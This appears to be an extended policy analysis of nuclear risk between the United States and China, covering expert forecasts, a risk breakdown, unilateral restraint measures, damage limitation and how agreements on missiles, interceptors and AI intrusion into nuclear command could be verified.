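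Famine remains a serious concern despite the uncertainty. The top row of the table has about 90% less soot than the middle row and about 90% fewer people without food, but that still leaves 255 million people without food, more than either war killed directly. We could leave famine out of the estimate only if the Los Alamos result also held for hundreds of larger explosions over dense cities.

### What forecasters expect

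Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of experts on the likelihood of nuclear war, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, between March and August 2024. A separate sample of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version. The main question was how likely it was that by 2045 nuclear weapons would "cause the death of more than 10 million humans" within a five-year period.

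| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% |

These figures cover every possible nuclear war. The experts also estimated the chance that, if a catastrophe happened, the rivalry between the United States and China would be its main cause. The median was 15% among the 12 experts who had chosen to answer questions on those two countries and 10% among the other 98. Multiplying these medians by the experts' 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2045 gives a chance of roughly 0.5% to 0.75% for one that began between the two countries.

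The survey also covered events before 2030. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan and a 10% chance of fighting between China and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year. The superforecasters' medians were 19% and 6%. Both groups thought either event would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

Earlier surveys covered different events, so their results are hard to compare. In 2005, 79 experts gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which is consistent with a 20% chance. In 2022, 88 superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

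Nobody knows how good such forecasts are. Most of the evidence that some people forecast consistently well comes from questions about the next one to six months. The 2024 survey also included very few people from East Asia. Estimates of nuclear risk can differ enormously even for short periods. In March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest.

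### Why 80 years of peace say little

If the chance of nuclear war had been the same every year since 1945, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be:

(1 − yearly chance)^81

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1%, the probability of going 81 years without one is 92%. If the yearly chance is 1%, that probability is still 44%. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower yearly chance, although it is ten times smaller. The record is strong evidence only against yearly chances above about 3.6%, or 31% per decade.

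The risk has not been constant either. For most of this period China had few weapons that could reach the United States, and neither country had AI that could search for missile trucks. The two countries have not fought a war since China became a nuclear power in 1964, so there is no record of how often such a war would turn nuclear.

### Breaking the risk into parts

Another approach is to split the risk into three parts and multiply them:

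chance of a US–China war in a decade × chance of nuclear use in that war × chance that nuclear use leads to a general exchange

The table starts with illustrative values of 10%, 10% and 20%. The survey gives some idea of whether these are reasonable. Extended to ten years, its forecasts of fighting between the two countries become about 17% for experts and 10% for superforecasters. The answers also imply that if there were a deliberate nuclear attack somewhere in the world before 2030, the chance that it would accompany or lead to a catastrophe by 2045 would be about 20% according to experts and 7% according to superforecasters.

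The survey did not ask about nuclear use in a US–China war, so the middle number is the least certain. Multiplying the last two inputs gives a 2% chance that a war would become a general exchange. In the survey, fighting between the two countries raised experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by about four percentage points and superforecasters' estimates by about one.

| | War in a decade | Nuclear use in the war | General exchange after use | Result per decade |
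|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| War twice as likely | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear use twice as likely | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |
| General exchange twice as likely | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Last two both doubled | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.8% |
| All three doubled | 20% | 20% | 40% | 1.6% |

Doubling any one input doubles the estimate, so halving the chance of a war over Taiwan lowers it as much as halving the chance that such a war turns nuclear. The starting estimate of 0.2% per decade is one chance in 500.

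AI would mainly change the second input, by making Chinese leaders doubt that they could retaliate or American leaders believe that they could disarm China. An American attack on China's nuclear forces would raise the third input, because China would probably aim its surviving missiles at cities. AI could also raise the first input if it led to a preventive attack or to overconfidence about winning a conventional war.

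AI may fall well short of doubling the risk, because fear of losing the conventional war was the main cause of nuclear use in the CSIS war games. Suppose this fear accounts for seven of the ten percentage points in the middle input, and doubts about retaliation account for the other three. If AI doubled only those three, the chance of nuclear use would rise from 10% to 13%, and the result from 0.2% to 0.26%. Warning software that exposed false alarms could reduce the risk.

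The forecasters' answers also suggest a modest effect. The median participant would not change their forecast of the risk of catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect, though some thought this would raise the risk and others thought it would lower it. If the five main nuclear powers jointly assessed the dangers of AI in nuclear command and suspended its riskiest uses, the median expert thought the risk would fall by a fifth, and the median superforecaster thought it would fall by 7%. But participants answered in 2024, when AI was less advanced than it is now.

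The multiplication leaves out nuclear wars that begin without a conventional one, such as a launch after a false alarm in peacetime. A 0.1% chance of such a war per decade would raise the total from 0.2% to 0.3%. It also leaves out an attack on nuclear forces that could kill millions in both countries without leading to a general exchange.

Uncertainty about famine affects the expected number of deaths more than any of these changes. If a general exchange killed 200 million people directly, a 0.2% chance per decade would mean an average of 400,000 deaths per decade. If another 2.5 billion starved, the average would be 5.4 million, more than 13 times as high. Doubling all three inputs would multiply the average by eight.

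## Choosing restraint that each state can exercise alone

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on nuclear limits soon. Zhao sees "little foreseeable prospect" of such an agreement and thinks the danger depends more on whether each government's own policies fit its stated aim of preventing nuclear war. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that governments can adapt Cold War treaties to a world with three large nuclear powers.

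Either government could still restrain itself without waiting for the other. It gives up little by trying a step that is easy to reverse, but that ease also makes the step less reassuring to the other side.

Zhang concludes that how far China expands its arsenal will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that the United States decides to build.

### What the United States could do

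The least demanding step would be for the United States to say openly that it accepts mutual vulnerability with China. Washington has traditionally refused to do so. Glaser and Fetter (2016) note that the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review took no clear position on the question, and they quote Chinese experts who thought something must be seriously wrong if Washington could not answer "so simple a question". *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (Zhao 2022) urged the two governments to talk about it.

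Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China in August 2026. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that he said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". A formal statement would go further, though the next president could easily withdraw it. It would be more convincing if war plans changed too. NBC News has reported that the Pentagon's current nuclear review will put less emphasis on damage limitation.

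A cap on missile defence would be harder to reverse. China fears that American interceptors could stop the few missiles left after a first strike. On the rough inputs used earlier, a Chinese force on high alert would send about 113 warheads towards the United States. With a 55% success rate, the present 44 interceptors would stop at most about 24 of them, even if China used no decoys. A cap near 44 interceptors, with none in orbit, would leave China confident that it could retaliate once its forces were on alert. After a surprise attack, only about nine warheads would be heading for the United States, so China would still need good decoys. The United States would give up some protection against a growing North Korean force and most of the missile defence that President Trump ordered in 2025.

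Limiting the systems that track Chinese launchers is more difficult. Glaser and Fetter wanted the United States to forgo three new systems: real-time surveillance of mobile missiles, defences against Chinese intercontinental missiles, and large numbers of fast long-range conventional weapons. The United States can no longer forgo the surveillance entirely, because its satellites already support moving-target tracking. It could still decide not to use them to follow nuclear launchers in peacetime, and could keep its attack submarines out of the Bohai. China might notice that the submarines were absent, but it could not check which targets American software was set to track.

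Tracking matters partly because of how China might respond. If better tracking cut the share of truck warheads that escape from 50% to 10%, about 48 fewer warheads would reach the United States. China could make up the loss with more trucks or by firing silo missiles on warning:

48 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80) = 750 more truck warheads

48 ÷ (0.80 × 0.80) = 75 silo warheads fired on warning

The first option would more than double China's stockpile, while the second needs only a third of the warheads China already assigns to silos. Better netting and decoys might be cheaper than either. But if the United States could still find China's missile trucks, that would push China towards launch on warning.

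In a conventional war, the United States could order its forces to spare China's intercontinental missile launchers, missile submarines, warning radars and nuclear command posts. Chinese leaders would then be less likely to mistake the fighting for the start of a disarming attack. The DF-26 missile can also carry a nuclear warhead, but it would be hard to spare because China would be using it to strike Guam. China could judge American restraint only by which forces survived, and it might attribute their survival to its own camouflage. An American submarine commander could also sink a Chinese missile submarine by mistake.

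Washington could also forgo AI-enabled attacks on China's nuclear command system. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official discussions warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

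China could never confirm that the United States was keeping out of its launch networks, because failing to find an intruder does not prove that there isn't one. But this restraint would reduce the danger even if nobody in Beijing believed in it, because Chinese engineers would have no American code to find. The rule would have to cover spying as well as sabotage, since the victim can't easily tell them apart, so the United States would lose some intelligence about China's alert level.

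### What China could do

China could explain what its larger arsenal is for and where the growth will stop. According to Zhao, the unexplained expansion is one reason Washington increasingly worries that China would use nuclear weapons first. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* calls Beijing's statements about its forces deliberately vague and argues that the uncertainty puts stress on Japan and South Korea.

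China has had a rough standard before for how large a nuclear force it needs. In 1958, Zhang recounts, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. In the 1980s China stopped expanding its force once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It could now state roughly what force it needs against the United States, and make its ceiling depend on the size of American missile defences.

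China's top leaders would have to explain the strategy themselves. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao's observation that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about it. A ceiling on warheads would also leave some questions open. Gorgoń argues that sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of China's change of doctrine than the number of warheads.

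China could also promise not to rely on launch on warning, and keep its warheads away from the silos in peacetime. It would give up the chance to save many silo missiles from a first strike but greatly reduce the risk of a launch after a false alarm. It could keep its new warning satellites and radars, which also help show that an alarm is false. Cancian and colleagues estimate that mounting all the warheads would take about a month of visible work, so the United States would probably notice if China reversed this policy.

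Separating nuclear from conventional missiles would reduce the danger of an American mistake. China could keep nuclear DF-26s at their own bases, with their own crews and communications, and make the other launchers purely conventional. Chinese commanders would object that this tells the United States which launchers it can attack without risking nuclear war. That is a real military disadvantage, but the present arrangement exposes China's nuclear missiles to attacks meant for conventional ones. American satellites could show that the bases were separate, but not which type of warhead each missile carried.

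Restraint over Taiwan would reduce the risk most, since a war over the island is the most likely way for a nuclear war to start. It would also be the hardest step for Beijing. Cronin and Tsujihiro report in *Trump-Xi Summit's Nuclear Shadow over Asia* that Xi's main message to Trump in May 2026 was that stable relations require Washington to avoid "mishandling" Taiwan. China could help without renouncing force altogether, by not massing landing ships near the island or not setting a deadline for unification. American satellites would see the ships if they began to gather.

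The table compares these steps, along with publishing some numbers about the force, which is discussed below.

| Step | Fear it would reduce | Main cost | Could the other side see it? | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Accept mutual vulnerability openly | Washington wants to escape retaliation | Doubts among allies | Yes, but only the words | One speech |
| Cap missile defence | Interceptors will stop the surviving missiles | Less protection against North Korea | Mostly, though interceptors on ships are harder to count | Years |
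| Limit tracking of launchers and submarines | China's missiles cannot hide | Less warning of Chinese preparations | Very little | Days for software, years for satellites |
| Spare nuclear forces in a conventional war | The war is a disarming attack | Some useful targets survive | Only during the war, and imperfectly | Minutes |
| Stay out of nuclear command networks | Launch orders will not get through | Some intelligence and an unproven weapon | No | Perhaps years to regain access |
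| **China** | | | | |
| Explain the build-up and set a ceiling | China wants parity or a means of coercion | Less freedom to expand | The statement and the silos, but not the warheads | One speech, then years of building |
| Not rely on launch on warning | A false alarm starts a war | Silo missiles lost in a first strike | Partly, through warhead storage | About a month |
| Separate nuclear and conventional missiles | Any DF-26 might be nuclear | Conventional launchers become easier to attack | Bases, but not warheads | Quick for missiles, slow for networks |
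| Hold back over Taiwan | An invasion is coming | Less pressure on Taiwan | Yes | The time needed to gather a fleet |
| Publish some numbers | The force may be far larger than it looks | Possible weaknesses revealed | Yes, but it could not check them | Cannot take back published facts |

Capping missile defence and storing warheads separately look most useful as reassurance, because the other side could see much of each measure and would have some warning if either were reversed. The promises about wartime targets and hacking are still worth keeping because they stop a government from causing a crisis by accident.

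### The case for damage limitation

The main American objection to restraint is that a government should save as many of its people as it can if deterrence fails. On the rough inputs and casualty estimates used earlier, much better tracking of trucks and submarines could cut retaliation by a Chinese force on high alert from about 90 warheads to 24, which would spare roughly 13 to 20 million Americans from death or injury. A president with that ability might also bargain harder in a crisis, and China might be more cautious.

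Green and Long replied to Glaser and Fetter that damage limitation is far more technically plausible in a long arms race than they allow, and that it can make a vital contribution to American strategy. American success in tracking Soviet submarines partly supports their argument.

Damage limitation could be worth having even if it made war more likely. Measuring harm roughly by the number of warheads that arrive, it reduces the expected harm as long as:

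chance of nuclear war with it ÷ chance without it < harm without it ÷ harm with it

The right-hand side is 90 ÷ 24, or 3.75, so better tracking would be worthwhile unless it almost quadrupled the chance of war, and few critics claim that it would.

But that calculation assumes that the United States always strikes first. If China launched everything before the attack landed, about 385 warheads would arrive, and tracking trucks would make no difference. Suppose half of all nuclear wars began that way. Tracking would then reduce the average harm only from about 238 warheads to 205, and the break-even ratio would drop from 3.75 to 1.16. A 16% rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit, and a smaller rise could be enough if tracking also made China quicker to fire.

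Glaser and Fetter expect the benefit to disappear anyway, because China can defeat the tracking. If China restored the total to 90, the ratio would be exactly 1, and any increase in the chance of war would be a net loss. They also ask how much damage the United States would have to prevent for the effort to matter. At one end they put ten warheads on cities, and at the other an attack equivalent to 40 one-megaton weapons, which could kill a fifth of the American population. Ninety Chinese warheads of 300 kilotons would be about equivalent to that. (This death toll is several times higher than the one given earlier for 90 warheads, at least partly because it includes fires.)

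In 2016, Glaser and Fetter expected China to have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030. China already has 132 mobile launchers for such missiles, in addition to its silos. This growth strengthens their view that the United States cannot keep a useful ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, although we cannot infer from it how well China would hide those launchers from AI.

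Glaser and Fetter worry more about the cycle described earlier, in which China's efforts to protect its launchers in a crisis look like preparation for an attack and give American leaders a reason to strike early. They consider an early American attack extremely unlikely unless nuclear war already seemed probable. But they point out that these dangers could arise even if the United States could not limit damage, as long as one side believed that it could.

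Another objection is that fear of nuclear war helps prevent conventional war. China might feel safer invading Taiwan if it knew that the United States could never disarm it. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The CSIS war games lend it some support, because Chinese teams felt freer to use nuclear weapons around Taiwan when the United States could not disarm China. But the games began with an invasion, so they cannot show whether more fear would have prevented one.

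Glaser and Fetter reply that the risk of a large war escalating in ways nobody foresaw should be enough to deter Beijing. They add that a war might grow out of a small clash that neither government expected to spread. In that case, the added pressure to use nuclear weapons would not have deterred anything but would still make nuclear war more likely.

### What allies would fear

Japan and South Korea rely on American promises to defend them. An American president who admitted that China could destroy American cities might seem less likely to keep those promises. Cronin and Tsujihiro write that China's build-up is already unsettling Asian allies. In the worst case, an ally might build its own nuclear weapons.

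The United States faced this problem in Europe during the Cold War, when it could not limit the damage from a Soviet attack either. It kept its alliance together by stationing large forces there, integrating them with its allies' forces, deploying shorter-range nuclear weapons and planning limited nuclear strikes. Glaser and Fetter think Japan is easier to protect than West Germany was, because an invader would have to cross the sea. China would also almost certainly attack American bases in a large war with Japan, which makes American involvement more credible. Glaser and Fetter do not think the United States would need to base nuclear weapons in Japan.

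Japan can also count Chinese missiles itself, so an American statement would not reveal a vulnerability that Japanese planners had missed. The statement could still look like a loss of resolve, particularly if the Japanese government first heard about it on the news. The United States could reduce that risk by consulting its allies beforehand and announcing stronger conventional defences alongside the statement.

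This reply is weakest where it relies on the conventional balance, because China has had ten years to improve its forces since 2016. Glaser and Fetter acknowledged that their assessment might change if China became much stronger and the allies did not keep up. They also treated Taiwan as an exception, since China could already reasonably imagine a successful invasion. Even there they opposed damage limitation, because they considered Taiwan a vital interest for China but a secondary one for the United States. Anyone who values Taiwan more highly will find that argument less persuasive.

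### Colby's case for limited nuclear options

Colby argues from the kind of war he thinks most likely, a regional one with local nuclear use. The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that he fears this more than a mass surprise attack on the United States. American stakes in such a war would be limited, so a threat to destroy China would be disproportionate. A president would probably refuse to carry it out, and an enemy might guess this. Colby therefore wants "rationally employable, limited options" that have some chance of keeping escalation under control.

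The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* traces this idea to a presidential memorandum of the 1970s, which called for a wide range of limited strikes meant to end a war at the lowest feasible level of conflict. The strikes were supposed to leave the enemy with important things still to lose and time to reconsider.

Colby's case for more nuclear weapons for regional wars is easier to reconcile with mutual vulnerability than damage limitation is, though adding weapons may not look like restraint. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby rejects plans that rest on total victory or assume that the United States will always be the more determined side. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that dropping damage limitation could remove the main justification for a larger long-range force.

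Supporters of a larger force disagree, arguing that a threat to use a few nuclear weapons is credible only if the United States would also win at every higher level of escalation. A congressional staff member told NBC News that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with the president's promise to make the nuclear deterrent "great again". The Arms Control Association replies that the supporters' approach is as untested as Colby's.

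Critics on the other side worry that Washington will come to rely on threats to use nuclear weapons first. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said declared policy would not change but said little about whether the new weapons were meant for starting a nuclear war or responding to one. The CSIS war games give some support to both views. In one game, a small American nuclear strike on Chinese troops restored the pre-war position, but three others ended in mass destruction after strikes in cities.

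Glaser and Fetter also support limited options, but only small ones, aimed at things China values and never at its nuclear forces or command system. They suggest targeting oil refineries, power plants and factories outside cities. A public American rule against nuclear and command targets would ease part of China's fear and still leave Colby his options. The risk of confusion would remain, because the US Navy plans to have a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032, and Chinese officers might not be able to tell it from a conventional one in flight. China's DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, poses a similar problem for the United States.

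### Beijing's two objections

Chinese leaders face a transparency dilemma. Keeping the size and location of their small nuclear force secret makes it safer, but also leads American planners to assume the worst and build more weapons.

China could ease the dilemma by publishing how many missiles its silos hold but not which silos hold them. An attacker who does not know which silos are loaded has to target all of them, whatever the total, so publishing the total is fairly safe.

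Disclosing even total numbers can be awkward for China, which has long relied on an attacker's uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty may come from Americans overestimating its force. If only ten silos held missiles and China admitted it, Washington would learn that the silo fields were mostly a bluff. Publishing a future ceiling would avoid this problem because it would not reveal how many weapons work today.

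The other objection is that the United States, with 3,700 warheads, should move before China, which has 620. Washington also reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, which China says it would never do. The objection is fair, but waiting for equal numbers could take decades. Halving the American stockpile would still leave it three times as large as China's, and Glaser and Fetter think the cuts that would reassure China are neither wise nor politically feasible.

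Delay also has disadvantages for China. Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and ordered a plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles. Supporters of a larger force argue that the United States may have to deter China and Russia at once. A credible Chinese ceiling on its own nuclear forces would weaken this argument.

Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials have also said the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking up nuclear issues. That may be a reason to postpone negotiations, but it doesn't prevent Beijing from announcing a ceiling. Perry World House, citing Wu's 2025 article on China's arms-control tradition, considers understanding Chinese thinking essential to any new approach.

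The United States could meet the complaint without first cutting its arsenal, by accepting mutual vulnerability and capping its interceptors. China could then announce a ceiling that would last as long as the American cap.

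## Drafting agreements that both states can check

A Chinese ceiling tied to an American cap would last longer if the two governments agreed how to count each other's weapons and what to do about a suspected breach, but they have agreed on neither. Their statements about AI and nuclear weapons deal with who makes decisions, and none limits the tracking, hacking or missile defence that could leave China unable to retaliate.

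Some proposals address these threats, but governments could check compliance with some of them much better than with others. Governments can use satellites to count silos and detect missile launches, but not to count copies of a program or learn what another government intends to do with it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement, which Saltini and Pan (2024) discuss in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, is political and has no legal force. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in the command system. Perry World House adds that governments have fairly easily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally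 renounced them.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two arrangements. The White House described them as a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council announced the same arrangements but called the technology AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither announcement defined "incident", so the term could cover anything from a company's program running out of control to a military cyberattack.

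China's account of the summit added that "AI must be kept under human control" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. China's foreign ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

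The most recent understanding is also the vaguest. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always have a part in military decisions made by SI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

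No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" but did not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If Beijing later denied the agreement, Washington would have no text to cite.

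Beijing may not want to deny it. Its defence ministry said in March that humans must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But both countries have avoided firmer commitments. They turned down a declaration on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

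### Why human control does not protect a second strike

If American software located all of China's missile trucks, and a president read the list and ordered an attack to disarm China, the United States would still have kept both the Lima pledge and the Shenzhen understanding, because a human made the decision. China would also have kept them if its leader had three minutes to decide and fired because of a false alarm.

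A rule about who gives the order to use nuclear weapons is worth keeping because it forbids automatic launch. It does not make China's missiles harder to find, its networks harder to hack or its warheads harder to intercept.

Bessent's wording is also weaker than the Lima statement, because an officer can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, pairs American proposals with Chinese ones. Its Chinese author, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang says such a definition will require more research on how armed forces use AI.

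Even with a shared definition, each government would mostly have to take the other's word that it was complying. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that countries mainly assess their own compliance with the rules on autonomous weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For example, both governments could promise to always show their leaders the separate satellite and radar reports alongside any AI assessment that combines them. That would help expose a fault like the one at NORAD in 1979, but neither country could confirm that the other was keeping the promise.

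### Why missiles are easier to check than software

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable test can show beforehand that an AI system will do harm.

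They also list reasons why AI is hard to limit by treaty: private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Perry World House thinks these obstacles are often overstated. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement reached now would not be obsolete within months. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, so diplomats could refer to them more easily than to secret programmes. This argument is convincing for AI in warning systems, which armed forces replace slowly, but less so for hacking, because an intelligence agency could start using a better model almost at once.

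An agreement on numbers can also still work if one side cheats a little. Suppose the United States promised to keep only 44 interceptors but hid another 20. At the 55% success rate seen in tests, the hidden interceptors would stop at most 11 more warheads. On the rough inputs used earlier, a Chinese force on high alert would send about 113. China could therefore tolerate missing a few interceptors as long as it could detect a hundred. An agreement on software has no such margin, because a single program in the wrong network might delay every launch order.

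| Commitment | What the other side could check | How a breach would show | What would stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap launchers | Silos from orbit, trucks through displays | New silos or undeclared trucks | Which silos hold missiles |
| Cap interceptors | Interceptor silos and flight tests | New silos or a test from orbit | How many interceptors are on ships |
| Give notice of missile launches | Launches, by infrared satellite | A launch without notice | What the missile carries |
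| Keep attack submarines out of an area | Only what sonar detects | A sonar contact | Whose submarine it was |
| Stay out of nuclear command networks | Almost nothing | Foreign code in a network | Who put it there and why |
| Report AI incidents | Whether a message comes and the activity stops | Silence, or activity that continues | Whether the explanation is true |

### Counting launchers and interceptors

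China's 320 new silos are easy to count from space. Missile launchers on trucks are harder to count, but under the START treaty of 1991, either the United States or the Soviet Union could ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open at a particular base, where satellites could photograph them. China could display its launchers in the same way, one base at a time. This would show where those launchers were at a known moment, but they could then drive away.

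Inspectors could also check a promise to store warheads away from the silos. If China secretly mounted warheads in 32 of the 320 silos and inspectors opened 20 silos at random, they would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one warhead. They would also learn which of the 20 held missiles, but China could move those missiles afterwards. A neutron detector like the one used on Soviet missiles might confirm that the DF-26s at a declared conventional base had no nuclear warheads. China has never allowed such inspections of its nuclear forces, so agreeing to them would be a very large step for Beijing.

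On the American side, China can watch for new interceptor silos in Alaska and California. A large number of American interceptors in orbit would alarm China, and the United States could not hide the launches, but some of the interceptors might look like communications satellites. A ban on flight tests of space-based interceptors would be easier to check, and a president would be unlikely to rely on interceptors that had never flown. The ban would have to come soon, because the tests are due to start in 2027.

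Interceptors on ships are the largest gap in verification because their launch tubes can also hold other missiles. Inspectors could count the interceptors as they left the factory, as American and Soviet inspectors did with missiles at each other's plants after the 1987 treaty. The navy would still need interceptors against shorter-range missiles, so the two governments would have to agree on a limit above zero.

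A breach of such limits need not cause a crisis. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. Washington could let the dispute run for years because it could monitor the unfinished radar by satellite.

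### Missile tests and submarine patrols

Notice of missile launches is the easiest commitment to check. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, including the launch and impact areas. China signed a notification agreement with Russia in 2009. If China or the United States broke a similar agreement, the other's infrared satellites would probably detect the unannounced launch.

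Perry World House counts China's July 2026 missile test in the Pacific as only its third there, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024. Because these tests are so rare, an unannounced one would be especially alarming. Advance notice would make officers and warning software less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though it would not make either country's missiles harder to destroy. An attacker could disguise a strike as an announced test, so the agreement should allow only one or two missiles at a time, far too few to disarm either country.

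Limits on tracking missile submarines would protect China's second strike more directly, but China would struggle to check them. The United States could promise to keep its attack submarines out of the Bohai, and China could promise to keep submarines and underwater drones away from American missile submarine bases. Suppose Chinese sonar had a 10% chance each month of detecting an American submarine in the Bohai. It would probably miss a one-month visit, but it would have a 72% chance of detecting a submarine that stayed all year (1 − 0.9¹²).

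A sonar contact would not prove that the United States had broken a promise to keep its submarines away from China's patrol areas. The submarine might belong to another country, or the contact might be false, and China could not publish its recordings without revealing how good its sensors were. The United States could also send its submarines back within days of a war starting, when China would most need them to stay away. A ban on large networks of seabed sensors near the other side's patrol areas would be easier to check, because such networks take a long time to build and are hard to conceal.

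### Hacking and the incident channel

The Brookings proposals on attacks against nuclear command systems mainly cover attacks that AI starts by itself. AsiaOne reports that Melanie Sisson, the American author, wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang wants a red line against AI attacking such systems autonomously. Both rules would reduce the danger of an accident, but neither would stop a president from ordering the same attack at the start of a first strike. Protecting China's launch orders would require a ban on all intrusions into its nuclear command system, including those ordered by humans.

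Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack. The hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The weakness of a denial is that an attacker would send one too. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much a message should reassure the country that receives it. Before any message, that country sees a 20% chance that the intrusion is the start of an attack. An innocent government would send a denial 90% of the time and stop the activity 80% of the time. An attacker would send a denial 60% of the time but stop the activity only 10% of the time.

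| What the other government does | Chance that it is attacking |
|---|---|
| Sends a denial | 14% |
| Sends a denial and the activity stops | 2% |
| Sends nothing | 50% |

Stopping the activity is far more reassuring than denying it, so the rules for the channel should focus on what each government must do. Silence is alarming in this example only because an innocent government would usually answer, but China might stay silent even if it were innocent. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says Chinese officials do not want to talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An incident channel would therefore need a standard first message that a duty officer could send without asking anyone.

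### A sample commitment

A ban on intrusion and the incident channel could be combined in a text like this:

> Neither country will enter the computers and networks that the other uses to detect a nuclear attack or to order the use of nuclear weapons. This covers spying and sabotage, whether by people or AI systems. A country that finds an intruder will report it through the incident channel. The other country will reply within 30 minutes, stop any activity on its territory that could be responsible, and explain what happened within three days.

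Suppose Chinese warships are exercising near Taiwan when engineers in Beijing find an AI program copying files from a computer that relays radar data. The program is sending the files to a rented server in California. A Chinese duty officer reports this through the channel. The American officer who receives the message does not know whether the program belongs to an intelligence agency, a security company or a third country that rented the server.

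If the program belongs to an American agency, the agency can stop it within minutes. But stopping it right after the complaint would amount to a confession, so the agency would be tempted to keep quiet. The agreement should therefore say that stopping an activity is not an admission of responsibility. If the program belongs to a company, the government can have the server switched off. If it belongs to a third country, the program might move to another server and keep running, and Chinese officers might conclude that the Americans were lying.

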